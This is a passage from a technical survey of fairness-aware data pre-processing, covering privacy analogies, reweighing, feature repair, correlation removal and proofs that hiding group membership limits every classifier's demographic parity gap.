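Zemel and colleagues compare differential privacy with fairness by treating the data as a matrix with a row for each person and a column for each feature. Differential privacy requires that no single row have much influence on the output, while fairness requires that the column S not influence decisions. They also see a close link to individual fairness, because a differentially private algorithm behaves similarly on similar databases and an individually fair classifier treats similar people similarly.

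Because the two constraints differ, a differentially private model can still discriminate. If a lender trains one on its past borrowers, the privacy protection conceals whether any one borrower was in the records, but the model still learns that people in North repay more often. It can therefore approve applicants from North and refuse those from South, as before.

To obtain fairness, the producer has to apply the same inequality to groups in place of databases. Suppose that no set of representations is more than e^ε times likelier for one group than for the other. Take any classifier and let a be the higher of its two approval rates and b the lower. The inequality applies to approvals and also to refusals:

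a ≤ e^ε × b

1 − b ≤ e^ε × (1 − a)

Adding the two lines gives 1 + (a − b) ≤ e^ε × (1 − (a − b)), and therefore

a − b ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

For ε = 0.2, every classifier's demographic parity gap is at most 0.10. For ε = 1 the limit is 0.46, and for ε = 3 it is 0.91, which is hardly a limit at all. No smaller bound is possible. If Z consists only of a report of each person's group that is right 55% of the time, the ratio is 55/45, or 1.22, and a lender that approves everyone reported as group A has a gap of 0.10. (A later section derives a more general bound, which does not need the inequality to hold for every output.)

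One way to satisfy the condition is local differential privacy, which adds noise to each person's record until any two records produce similar outputs. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which this noise improved group fairness. The noise limits the gap between groups for every sensitive attribute at once, including those the producer never considered, but it also limits the gap between good and bad borrowers. With ε = 0.2, a lender's approval rate for people who will repay could be at most 10 percentage points higher than its rate for people who will default.

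Adding noise also worked less well in an earlier comparison. Monreale, Pedreschi and Giannotti (2014), in *Discrimination- and privacy-aware patterns*, protected patterns mined from personal data against both privacy breaches and discrimination. Their methods based on k-anonymity balanced protection and data quality better than those based on differential privacy, which adds noise.

Fair representations largely avoid this drawback because they only have to make the groups look alike, not every pair of people. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2020) explains that differential privacy relies on noise to make databases indistinguishable, whereas the paper's encoder learns to hide S under a parity constraint. The paper also adds noise to Z, but only so that one can estimate from a limited sample how well the encoder has hidden S.

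### Hiding one attribute and keeping the rest

The closest relatives of fair representation learning come from a branch of privacy research in which the publisher names one secret, S, and tries to release everything else. Ali Makhdoumi and colleagues gave the problem a precise form in 2014 and called it the privacy funnel:

minimise I(S; Z), subject to I(X; Z) ≥ R

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another and is zero if they are independent. The publisher sets R, the amount of information about X that Z must keep, and looks for the encoder whose Z contains the least information about S.

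Suppose borrowers live in one of two districts and have a high or low income, with all four combinations equally common. Everyone in one district belongs to group A and everyone in the other to group B, so income is unrelated to group. X then contains two bits of information. An encoder that merges the districts keeps one bit, the borrower's income, and reveals nothing about S. An encoder that merges the incomes also keeps one bit, the district, which reveals S completely. With R = 1, the privacy funnel selects the encoder that merges the districts. Makhdoumi and colleagues proposed an algorithm that searches for a solution through a series of such merges.

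The privacy funnel does not involve Y, so it suits a producer that does not know what its users will predict. Zemel and colleagues relate their method to the older information bottleneck, which compresses X as far as possible while keeping information about Y. Their representation must also predict Y, but it discards only the information about S and keeps as much of the rest of X as it can.

Mutual information is hard to calculate for data with many features. Jihun Hamm's minimax filters replace it with the errors of two trained models. One model, the attacker, learns to guess S from Z, and the other learns to predict Y from Z. Training then adjusts the filter, which is an encoder, to raise the attacker's lowest achievable error and lower the other model's. A phone could use such a filter to send data that shows whether its owner is walking or sitting without revealing who the owner is. Many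 neural methods for fair representations train an encoder against an adversary in the same way.

Both approaches measure average leakage, so they don't protect each individual as differential privacy does. If an encoder reveals the group of one person in a thousand and perfectly hides everyone else's, mutual information stays close to zero and the attacker's error barely changes.

### Where the analogy breaks down

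In privacy research the harm occurs when someone learns a secret, whereas in fairness it occurs when a decision uses group membership, which is often already known. Hajian observes that many people do not mind others knowing their ethnic origin but would object strongly if it contributed to a decision to refuse them credit. A loan officer who has met an applicant learns nothing new by recovering that person's sex from Z. The producer removes S from Z because a learning algorithm would otherwise use it to make decisions, so the producer's success depends on those decisions.

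The privacy conditions also lead only to demographic parity. In the earlier example, 70% of group A and 50% of group B repay. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would satisfy equalized odds, but each approval would be evidence that the applicant belongs to group A. A producer that treats S as a secret has to prevent this, even if it considers the decisions fair.

Protecting a different secret does not help either. Arcolezi and colleagues anonymised the Adult, COMPAS and ACSIncome datasets and trained classifiers on the results. They treated every feature, including sex and race, as a quasi-identifier, and the outcome to be predicted as the secret. On Adult, with k = 100, the difference between men's and women's true positive rates rose from 0.2 to nearly 0.8, and the demographic parity gap rose from 0.38 to almost 0.68. They attribute this to coarser categories and deleted records,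 which distort the relationship between group, features and outcome. The experiment is therefore a reason for caution about anonymised data in general, not about methods that hide S.

Arcolezi and colleagues found that most of their measures of individual fairness improved, because coarser records make people look alike, so a classifier treats them alike. They warn against taking this as evidence of fairer treatment.

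### Whether fair models leak more about their training data

Researchers have also asked whether making a model fair compromises the privacy of the people in its training data. They usually test this with a membership inference attack, in which an attacker uses the model's outputs to guess whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Random guessing is right half the time. Membership can itself be sensitive, since a person in the training data for a model that predicts reoffending must have a criminal record.

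Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that a fairness constraint increased the privacy risk for the people it was meant to help. They generated 2,500 artificial records and trained neural networks on half of them, with and without a constraint that enforced equalized odds. They then measured how accurately an attack could tell whether a record had been used in training. In the smallest subgroup, minority members with a negative label, the constraint raised the attack's accuracy from 61.8% to 69.2%. In the other three subgroups, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

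The cause was memorisation. The unconstrained network did badly on the smallest subgroup, and the constrained one met its target partly by memorising that subgroup's records, which raised its accuracy on them from 50.1% to 78.8%. Most of the fairness also disappeared on new data, where the largest difference between the groups' error rates was 0.275, compared with 0.001 on the training data.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, obtained the opposite result with photographs of celebrities. Their classifiers predicted whether a person was smiling, and sex was the sensitive attribute. The fairness intervention reduced the accuracy of membership attacks from 59.8% to 53.2%, because it made the model less confident about most of its training data. But an attacker who could query both the original model and the fair one did better than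 before the intervention, because it changed the scores of people in the training data differently from those of other people. A data producer that replaces a poorly cleaned representation with a better one may create a similar weakness, because its users can keep the old version and compare the two.

Tian and colleagues also tried to infer each person's sex. After the fairness intervention, the attack's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 47.5%, about the level of chance, when it used the model's predictions. It fell only from 83.4% to 82.9% when it used the model's internal features. The intervention had made the predictions fairer but left almost all the information about sex in the features. If a producer released those features as Z, any user could recover S.

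Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, help explain the conflicting results. They tested five fairness methods on variants of six datasets and measured leakage separately for each subgroup. Three of the methods alter or reweight the training data, one acts during training and one adjusts the finished model's outputs. None trains an encoder. The methods did not consistently increase leakage, and their effect depended on the method, the type of model and the size of the subgroup. Adding differential privacy reliably reduced leakage, but for some subgroups, often the underrepresented ones, it also reduced the model's accuracy almost to chance.

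## Changing labels, weights and features in the training data

Some cleaning methods keep the data in its original format. The lender still receives a table of borrowers with incomes, debts and repayment records, but the producer has changed some entries or the weight given to some rows. People can read the new table and compare it with the original.

| Method | What the producer needs | What it changes | What happens to a new applicant |
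|---|---|---|---|
| Massaging | X, S and Y | Some labels | Nothing |
| Reweighing | S and Y | The weight of each record | Nothing |
| Feature repair | X and S | Numerical features | The producer repairs X, using S |
| Optimized pre-processing | X, S and Y | Features and labels, partly at random | The producer transforms X, using S |
| Correlation removal | X and S | All features | The producer adjusts X, using S |

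### Changing labels

Massaging changes some people's labels so that the groups have equal positive rates. Kamiran and Calders first proposed it in 2009, and their *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2011) presents it as one of several ways to learn a fair classifier from discriminatory data. In one of the paper's three scenarios, an employment agency wants to learn from past hiring, in which companies favoured white men for board positions.

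Suppose 50 women and 50 men applied for jobs, and the companies hired 10 of the women (20%) and 30 of the men (60%). The producer first trains an ordinary model to estimate each applicant's chance of being hired. It then lists the rejected women from the highest score to the lowest, and the hired men from the lowest score to the highest. Finally, it flips the labels of the first M people on each list, where

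M = gap × (number of women) × (number of men) / (total number)

Here M = 0.4 × 50 × 50 / 100 = 10. Ten rejected women become "hired" and ten hired men become "rejected", so each group now has 20 positive labels out of 50. The total is still 40 positive labels, and no method that preserves this total could equalise the rates with fewer changes. Because the people relabelled are the most borderline cases, the changes should reduce accuracy only slightly.

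The method makes less sense for loans than for hiring. A hiring decision may have been wrong, but a borrower who defaulted did not repay, and a bank has little use for a record changed to show repayment. Kamiran and Calders also admit that measuring accuracy against the original labels, as they do, is debatable if those labels result from discrimination.

### Changing weights

Reweighing equalises the positive rates without changing any record. Each person receives a weight that depends only on their group and label:

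w(s, y) = P(S = s) × P(Y = y) / P(S = s, Y = y)

The numerator is the share of people who would have this combination of group and label if the two were independent, and the denominator is the share who actually have it. The weights for the same 100 applicants are as follows.

| Applicants | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, hired | 10 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 2 | 20 |
| Women, rejected | 40 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.75 | 30 |
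| Men, hired | 30 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.67 | 20 |
| Men, rejected | 20 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5 | 30 |

A learning algorithm that uses the weights counts each hired woman as two people and each hired man as two thirds of one. In the weighted data, both groups have a positive rate of 40%.

Not every algorithm can use weights. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of standard descriptions of bias mitigation methods, lists this as a limitation of reweighing. For algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and delete others until the four combinations have the right sizes. They can choose these records at random or choose those closest to the boundary between acceptance and rejection, a method they call preferential sampling.

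They tested all these methods on the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Men were 19.45 percentage points more likely than women to have a high income. A decision tree trained on the original data had a demographic parity gap of 16.48 points, and deleting the column for sex raised it slightly, to 16.65. Preferential sampling reduced the gap to 3.32 points and accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%. With a classifier that labels each person according to their seven nearest neighbours, preferential sampling reduced the gap from 17.93 points to 0.11. Massaging also did well, and reweighing did somewhat less well.

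The size of the remaining gap depended on the learning algorithm. When Kamiran and Calders applied massaging and increased the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour classifier from 1 to 19, both the gap and the accuracy rose. They concluded that the method has more effect on classifiers that are sensitive to small changes in the data. A data producer therefore cannot tell users how large their gap will be without knowing which algorithm they will choose.

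### Why equal labels do not guarantee equal decisions

Massaging and reweighing remove the link between S and Y but leave the link between S and X unchanged. In the example of the lender with two districts, 68% of borrowers in North and 54% in South repaid, and approving only applicants from North produced a gap of 0.70. After reweighing, the weighted repayment rate is 63% in both districts, so an indifferent lender that requires a 60% chance of repayment approves everyone and the gap disappears. But the postcodes are still in the data, so a malicious lender can still approve North and refuse South.

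An indifferent lender can also end up with a gap. Suppose the lender knows only whether each borrower has a high income, as 60% of group A and 20% of group B do. In both groups, 90% of people with high incomes repay and 40% of the others do, which gives the usual repayment rates of 70% and 50%. Reweighing changes the repayment rates the lender sees from 90% and 40% to 88% and 43%. With a threshold of 60%, the lender still approves everyone with a high income and nobody else, so its gap in approval rates is 0.40 with or without the weights.

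The weights can also harm a group. The formula simplifies to P(Y = y) / P(Y = y | S = s), the overall rate of a label divided by its rate in the person's group. A large group largely determines the overall rate, so its weights stay close to 1, while a small group's weights may be far from 1. Suppose 40% of 900 majority members and 80% of 100 minority members repay their loans, so the overall rate is 44%. The weight is 1.1 for a majority member who repaid, 0.55 for a minority member who repaid, and 2.8 for a minority member who defaulted. The model therefore learns to underestimate how often the minority repays.

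*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) studied this effect in simulated data, varying group sizes and base rates one at a time. Reweighting caused the loss of accuracy that comes with demographic parity, even when it was used to reduce differences in error rates. The loss was largest for small groups with higher base rates. It did not show up in overall accuracy, because a small group contributes little to the average.

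In another simulation, *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025), reweighing improved fairness only modestly when the classifier was trained once on a fixed dataset. It ranked second for fairness in 9 of 16 cases, and the classifier's performance fell in every scenario.

### Repairing features one at a time

To protect against a malicious user, the producer has to change X. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) proposed a repair based on ranks. Each person keeps their rank within their own group but receives the value at that rank in a distribution shared by all groups. The paper also linked the 80% rule to how well anyone can predict S from the other features.

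Suppose each group has five people, with the following incomes in thousands of dollars.

| Rank within group | Group A | Group B | Full repair, both groups | Half repair, group A | Half repair, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 32 | 20 | 26 | 29 | 23 |
| 2 | 40 | 28 | 34 | 37 | 31 |
| 3 | 52 | 32 | 42 | 47 | 37 |
| 4 | 60 | 44 | 52 | 56 | 48 |
| 5 (highest) | 80 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 65 |

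Feldman and colleagues' method leaves the labels unchanged. The shared feature value at each rank is the median of the groups' values at that rank, which for two groups is the midpoint. They chose the median because it minimises the total earth mover's distance between the shared distribution and the original ones.

A lender that approves incomes of at least 50 accepts three people in group A and one in group B, a gap of 0.40. After full repair, it accepts two in each group and the gap is zero. The gap is also zero for any other rule based on income, because the two groups now have the same five values.

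Partial repair moves each value only part of the way:

repaired value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × shared value

Setting λ = 0 changes nothing, and λ = 1 gives the full repair. With the half repair (λ = 0.5), the lender accepts two people in group A and one in group B, so the gap is 0.20. Both repairs preserve the order of people within each group, so the lender still favours the higher earners.

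However, the repair treats people with the same income differently. Someone who earns 60 receives a repaired income of 52 if they are in group A and 70 if they are in group B. The producer needs to know every new applicant's S to make the repair. Section 703(l) of Title VII would forbid an employer to repair test scores by race in this way. One of the three datasets that Feldman and colleagues repaired contains the test scores of the 118 firefighters in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. A producer can also rank people within groups defined by another attribute that is correlated with S. Feldman and colleagues compare this to the Texas rule that admitted the top 10% of every high school class to the state university.

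On their other two datasets, Feldman and colleagues averaged accuracy over positive and negative cases, so random guessing scores 50%. Full repair by sex reduced accuracy on Adult from about 74% to 72%. On German Credit, with borrowers divided at age 25, accuracy fell from about 72% to 50%, so the repaired data was useless for prediction. They suspect that the datasets explain the difference, because other methods also lost accuracy on German Credit. The method also requires features whose values have an order, so they deleted the others. The small loss on Adult therefore doesn't include any accuracy lost by deleting those features.

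They reported higher accuracy than earlier methods, including that of Zemel and colleagues, at any given level of fairness. But even before they repaired any data, their logistic regression was fairer and more accurate than the one used in the earlier comparison, so the repair may not account for all of the improvement. They suggest that their regression did better because they had set it to give both labels equal weight.

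### What repaired features can still reveal

The guarantee covers every classifier if the data has a single feature. With several features, the producer repairs each one separately, and combinations of them may still reveal S. Suppose half the people in each group have a high income and half have high debts. In group A, 80% of people have both a high income and high debts, or neither. In group B, only 20% do. Each feature already has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair changes nothing. A lender that approves people with both or neither accepts 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 60 percentage points.

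*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) addresses this problem by repairing all features together. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. The paper uses it to give the groups the same joint distribution of features, so that every combination of feature values is equally common in each group. A full repair of this kind therefore covers any classifier. It is harder to compute than repairing one feature at a time, because there is no obvious way to order people by several features at once. The producer also has to estimate how all the features vary together from a limited number of records.

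The original version also requires each person's protected attribute, S. *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (2023) presents repairs for data that lacks individuals' protected attributes.

### Limiting the change to each person

Feature repair does not limit how far any one person's record can move. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, made such a limit part of the method. Their producer looks for a random transformation that turns each person's features and label (X, Y) into a new pair (X′, Y′). It solves this problem:

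minimise Δ(distribution of (X′, Y′), distribution of (X, Y))

subject to

| P(Y′ = y | S = s) / P(Y′ = y | S = s′) − 1 | ≤ ε, for all groups s and s′ and both labels y

E[δ((x, y), (X′, Y′)) | S = s, X = x, Y = y] ≤ c, for every s, x and y

The first line keeps the new dataset as a whole similar to the old one, where Δ measures their difference. The second limits discrimination. With ε = 0.1, no group's rate of either label may be more than 10% higher than another's. The third limits distortion. The producer chooses a function δ that assigns a penalty to each possible change, and no person's expected penalty may exceed c. For usual choices of Δ the problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best solution.

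Without the third line, the producer could replace each person's record with one drawn at random from the whole population. The dataset would keep its overall distribution and the groups would have equal rates, but a borrower's record would be unrelated to the borrower.

Calmon and colleagues applied the method to about 5,000 defendants in the COMPAS data, with race and sex together as S. The features were age category, number of prior crimes and severity of the charge. They set a penalty of 10,000 for relabelling someone who had not reoffended as a reoffender, or for moving anyone's age or prior crimes by more than one category. With ε = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the share of each group labelled as reoffenders changed as follows.

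| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

Among young Black men who had reoffended, the most common change was to the label, which became "did not reoffend", followed by moving their age to the 25–45 category. The two limits can also conflict. With a stricter distortion limit of c = 0.25, no transformation could reduce ε to about 0.2.

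The second line of the problem restricts only the new labels, so it does not cover every classifier. Calmon and colleagues show that a classifier inherits the limit if it predicts Y′ well and can use S. Their method leaves S in the data, so a malicious user could discriminate directly. If the law requires the producer to remove S, the limit holds only under the extra condition that Y′ depends on S solely through X′. Adding this condition makes the problem non-convex, so a solver may miss the best solution.

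The published version of the paper, *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, tested how well the discrimination limit holds after training. Calmon and colleagues trained logistic regressions and random forests on data transformed with ε set to 0.05 and 0.1, and discrimination fell close to these targets. On COMPAS, their method lost more accuracy than that of Zemel and colleagues. They suggest this is because their transformed data had to keep the original variables and stay within the distortion limit, whereas Zemel and colleagues could search among other representations. On Adult, the method of Zemel and colleagues removed little of the discrimination at its recommended settings, though Calmon and colleagues note that they measured discrimination as a ratio and Zemel and colleagues as a difference. They do not claim that either method is better overall.

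The experiments used only two or three features, each with a few categories. The method has to estimate how often every combination of features, label and group occurs, and most combinations are rare or absent when there are many features.

### Removing linear correlation

Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for assessing and reducing unfairness, includes a simpler method called CorrelationRemover that works with many features. According to Fairlearn's *Preprocessing* guide, it predicts each feature from S with a linear regression, keeps only the residual (the part that the regression does not predict), and then drops S. A parameter α controls how much of the correlation it removes.

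If there are two groups, this means shifting each group's values so that the averages match. In the earlier example, the average income was 52.8 in group A and 36.8 in group B. Subtracting 8 from everyone in group A and adding 8 to everyone in group B brings both averages to 44.8.

| | Adjusted incomes |
|---|---|
| Group A | 24, 32, 44, 52, 72 |
| Group B | 28, 36, 40, 52, 68 |

The correlation with S is now zero, but group A's incomes are still more spread out. A classifier that approves only people with adjusted incomes between 26 and 70 accepts three of the five people in group A and everyone in group B. Linear models cannot learn this rule from a single feature, but decision trees can. The guide therefore describes the method as most suitable for linear models. Even with linear models, the method equalises only the groups' average scores, so approval rates may still differ at a particular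 threshold.

With yes-or-no features, the method can reveal S. Suppose two equally large groups, A and B, where 60% of group A and 40% of group B own a home, recorded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The method subtracts 0.1 from group A's values and adds 0.1 to group B's. Everyone in group A now has a value of −0.1 or 0.9, and everyone in group B has 0.1 or 1.1. The home ownership value, which was a weak clue to a person's group before the cleaning, now identifies the group with certainty.

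Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, found that the effect of the CorrelationRemover depended heavily on the classifier. They applied it to ACSIncome data from Alabama and trained three types of classifier on the result. It worked best with logistic regression, which is linear. With XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, it made the predictions much less fair than those based on the original data.

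Tabular foundation models raise the same problem. These models learn from many tables in advance, then make predictions about a new table from labelled examples without further training. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) shows that such models can reconstruct S from the changes that correlation removal makes, and that this increases unfairness. Transforming only the labelled examples, not new people's data, avoids this.

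Reweighing is not an option for these models either, because current versions do not accept weights. The three researchers instead trained a separate classifier to guess S and showed the model only examples of people whose group that classifier could not determine with confidence. This consistently improved fairness across eight datasets, with a slight loss of accuracy. It does not guarantee that other classifiers will be fair, because new applicants' features still reveal as much about S as before.

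## Why hiding group membership limits every classifier

The largest demographic parity gap that any classifier trained on Z can have depends only on how differently the two groups are distributed over the values of Z. A data producer therefore does not need to test every classifier that someone might train on its data, which would be impossible.

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, showed that a classifier's parity gap is a simple function of how well its decisions identify people's groups. McNamara and colleagues used this to derive a limit on the parity gap of every classifier that uses Z. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* proved the same limit in terms of how well an adversary can guess S from Z.

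### The proof

Suppose Z has a finite number of possible values. (For a continuous Z, integrals replace the sums.) Let A(z) be the share of group A with the value z, and B(z) the share of group B. Let g(z) be the probability that a classifier approves someone with that value. For most classifiers g(z) is 0 or 1, but it can be in between if the classifier makes some decisions at random.

A group's approval rate is the average of g over its members, so the gap is

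gap = | Σ g(z) A(z) − Σ g(z) B(z) | = | Σ g(z) × (A(z) − B(z)) |

The shares in each group add up to 1, so the differences A(z) − B(z) add up to 0. The positive differences, for values that are more common in group A, have some total T. The negative ones must then add up to −T. This T is the total variation distance between the two distributions:

T = ½ × Σ | A(z) − B(z) |

Because g(z) lies between 0 and 1, the sum in the formula for the gap reaches its largest value, T, when the classifier approves exactly the people whose value is more common in group A. It reaches its smallest value, −T, when the classifier instead approves exactly the people whose value is more common in group B. Every classifier's gap is therefore at most T. These two rules have a gap of exactly T, so no lower limit could cover every classifier.

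The adversary's score follows from the same sum. Let h(z) be the probability that the adversary guesses "group B" for someone with the value z. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on each group:

BA(h) = ½ × [ (1 − Σ h(z) A(z)) + Σ h(z) B(z) ] = ½ + ½ × Σ h(z) × (B(z) − A(z))

The last sum is at most T, and the adversary reaches T by always guessing the group in which the person's value is more common. If h* is this best possible adversary, then BA(h*) = ½ + ½T, and therefore

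gap ≤ T = 2 × BA(h*) − 1

We can check this with the lender that has two districts. Guessing people's groups from their postcodes had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, and 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70, the same gap that approving only applicants from North produced.

The proof makes no assumption about the learning algorithm, the user's intentions or what the user wants to predict. It also covers decisions with more than two outcomes. If a bank sets credit limits from Z, the share of people with a limit above $5,000, or any other amount, differs by at most T between the two groups. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) points out that if T is zero, even the predicted risk scores have the same distribution in both groups. With more than two groups, *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* defines the gap as the largest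 difference between any two, so the producer has to apply the limit to each pair.

### An example with three values

Suppose an encoder gives every applicant one of three values.

| Value of Z | Share of group A | Share of group B | Difference | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 | Group A |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | Either |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | Group B |

The distance T is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2. When Z has finitely many values, *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) calculates the best adversary's balanced accuracy by adding the larger share in each row and halving the total. Here that accuracy is ½ × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4) = 0.6, and 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, which equals T.

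A lender that approves only applicants with the value 3 accepts 20% of group A and 40% of group B, a gap of 0.2. Of the eight ways to choose which values to approve, four have a gap of 0.2 and four have no gap, so a producer that tested only one or two classifiers could easily conclude that the data was clean.

A weak adversary misleads in the same way. Suppose the producer's adversary follows the best rule for half the applicants and guesses at random for the rest. It scores 0.55, which suggests a maximum gap of 0.1, half the true figure. The score proves that a gap of 0.1 is possible but doesn't rule out larger ones. The producer also has to estimate the shares from a limited sample, which a later section covers.

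The adversary must see Z itself. If it sees only one classifier's decisions, it can detect only that classifier's gap, as *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* explains. In the example, if a lender approves the value 2, an adversary that sees only the lender's decisions would score 0.5, although Z permits a gap of 0.2.

The score must also be balanced accuracy. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, as it is among the lender's past borrowers. In a population of 300, 40 people from each group then have the value 3, so nobody can guess their group better than chance. Guessing group A for everyone is correct for two thirds of the population, and using Z cannot improve on that. An adversary judged by ordinary accuracy would therefore appear to learn nothing from Z.

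### The four-fifths rule

The 80% rule, also called the four-fifths rule, requires the lower selection rate to be at least 0.8 times the higher one. Feldman and colleagues linked this ratio to balanced accuracy before the result for the gap appeared.

Suppose a classifier selects a share β of the disadvantaged group and fails the rule. The other group's rate is then more than β / 0.8 = 1.25β, so the gap is more than 0.25β. Guessing people's groups from these decisions has a balanced accuracy of half the gap above chance. A classifier that fails the rule is therefore possible only if

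BA(h*) > ½ + β/8

If β is 40%, the threshold is 0.55. If the best possible adversary scores below that, every classifier that selects at least 40% of the disadvantaged group will satisfy the rule.

The limit weakens as β falls. For a job that only 4% of the disadvantaged group get, the threshold is 0.505, barely distinguishable from chance. Feldman and colleagues warn that an employer could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group without hiring them, which lowers β and makes discrimination harder to detect.

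Menon and Williamson therefore caution that an adversary's failure to predict group membership does not rule out disparate impact unless one also knows the selection rates. If a classifier selects 1% of one group and nobody from the other, the ratio of selection rates is zero, but its decisions predict group membership with a balanced accuracy of only 0.505. They also prove that if group membership can be predicted with a balanced accuracy above 0.6, some classifier fails the four-fifths rule. In the three-value example, the balanced accuracy is exactly 0.6, and approving only the value 3 gives a ratio of 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

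McNamara and colleagues found the exact limit on the ratio for all classifiers. The worst classifier approves only people with the single most revealing value of Z, so the lowest possible ratio is the smallest ratio between the two groups' shares in any row of the table. The limit on the gap, by contrast, depends on the total over all values. To make every classifier pass the four-fifths rule, the producer must ensure that no value is more than 1.25 times as common in one group as in the other. This is the differential privacy inequality applied to groups, with ε = 0.22. It is much stricter than requiring a small T, because one rare but revealing value is enough to violate it.

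### The limit from mutual information

Some producers measure leakage by the mutual information between Z and S. This quantity cannot increase when someone processes Z further, so a decision never contains more information about S than Z does. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, point out that this fact alone implies nothing about parity. They supplied the missing step by proving that

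I(Z; S) ≥ (1 − π) × f(π × gap) + π × f((1 − π) × gap)

where π is one group's share of the population and, for the values that arise here, f(v) = v²/2 + v⁴/36 + v⁶/288. The right-hand side grows with the gap, so a cap on mutual information also caps the gap of every classifier.

However, the cap on the gap is loose. If the two groups are equally large, the mutual information in the example with three values is 0.030 nats. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.) The formula then caps the gap at 0.49, although the true maximum is 0.2.

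The difference has two causes. Gupta and colleagues' proof bounds the gap by the sum of |A(z) − B(z)|, which is 2T, when T would be enough. Using T halves the result to 0.24. The rest of the difference comes from the inequality that converts information into distance, which has to hold for every pair of distributions with the same mutual information. If Z were only a report of each person's group that was right 60% of the time, T would also be 0.2, but the mutual information would be only 0.020 nats. The three values contain more information because their leakage is uneven. The value 2 reveals nothing about group, while the value 3 reveals more than such a report would. The formula uses only the total amount of information, so it must allow for the case in which that amount produces the largest gap.

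McNamara and colleagues derived another limit from the uncertainty about S that remains when Z is known, H(S|Z). They wanted to avoid the best adversary's sharp cut-off between guessing A and guessing B, which makes its score sensitive to small estimation errors. Let q be the number between 0 and ½ for which a coin that lands heads with probability q is as uncertain as S is once Z is known. Then

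gap ≤ 1 − q / (share of the larger group)

With equal groups, the limit for the example is 0.24, about half that of Gupta and colleagues, but the limit can be useless when the groups differ in size. Two thirds of the lender's borrowers are in group A, so even if Z were independent of S, q would be one third and the limit would be 1 − (1/3) / (2/3) = 0.5. The formula of Gupta and colleagues correctly gives zero in this case.

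Researchers still cap mutual information, partly because removing all of it can make the representation useless. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) describes a condition under which perfect parity leaves no utility. The lender's postcodes meet this condition when they are the only feature. North and South contain different proportions of group A, so any Z that carries information about the district also carries information about the group. The paper therefore designs representations that may leak a small, fixed amount of information about the group.

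### The version for equalized odds

Equalized odds compares only people with the same true outcome, so the distance has to do the same. Let T₁ be the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z among people who repay, and T₀ the distance among people who default. Applying the earlier proof to each of these populations separately gives

difference in true positive rates ≤ T₁

difference in false positive rates ≤ T₀

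*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* adds the two differences and limits their sum with a single adversary whose inputs are Z and each person's true label.

A small T does not imply a small T₁ or T₀. Suppose each group has 100 people, and an encoder assigns each person a value of 1 or 0 as follows.

| Outcome and representation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will repay, Z = 1 | 50 | 50 |
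| Will repay, Z = 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Will default, Z = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Will default, Z = 0 | 30 | 50 |

Half of each group has Z = 1, so T is zero and every classifier satisfies demographic parity. But a lender that approves everyone with Z = 1 and no one else approves all the good borrowers in group B and only 71% of those in group A. T₁ is 0.29, because 29% of the good borrowers in group A have Z = 0 and none of those in group B do.

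The errors in the table are also all in group A, which has an error rate of 20%, while group B has none. Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates, here 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* stresses that this limits only the sum, so one group may have all the errors.

The producer needs the task's labels to calculate T₁ and T₀, so a credit bureau that does not know who repaid cannot calculate them. The result also applies to only one task. A representation with small distances among people who repay and among those who default may have large distances among people who make an insurance claim and among those who do not. By contrast, the limit on the demographic parity gap covers both tasks and requires no labels.

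Some versions cover fewer classifiers. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) uses distance covariance to measure the dependence that remains within each true label, and derives a limit on the gap from the square root of that measure. This limit applies to a restricted class of smooth functions. For a yes-or-no decision, the paper adds a term for how poorly such functions approximate it, so an irregular decision rule could have a larger gap.

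### Extra data and unnamed groups

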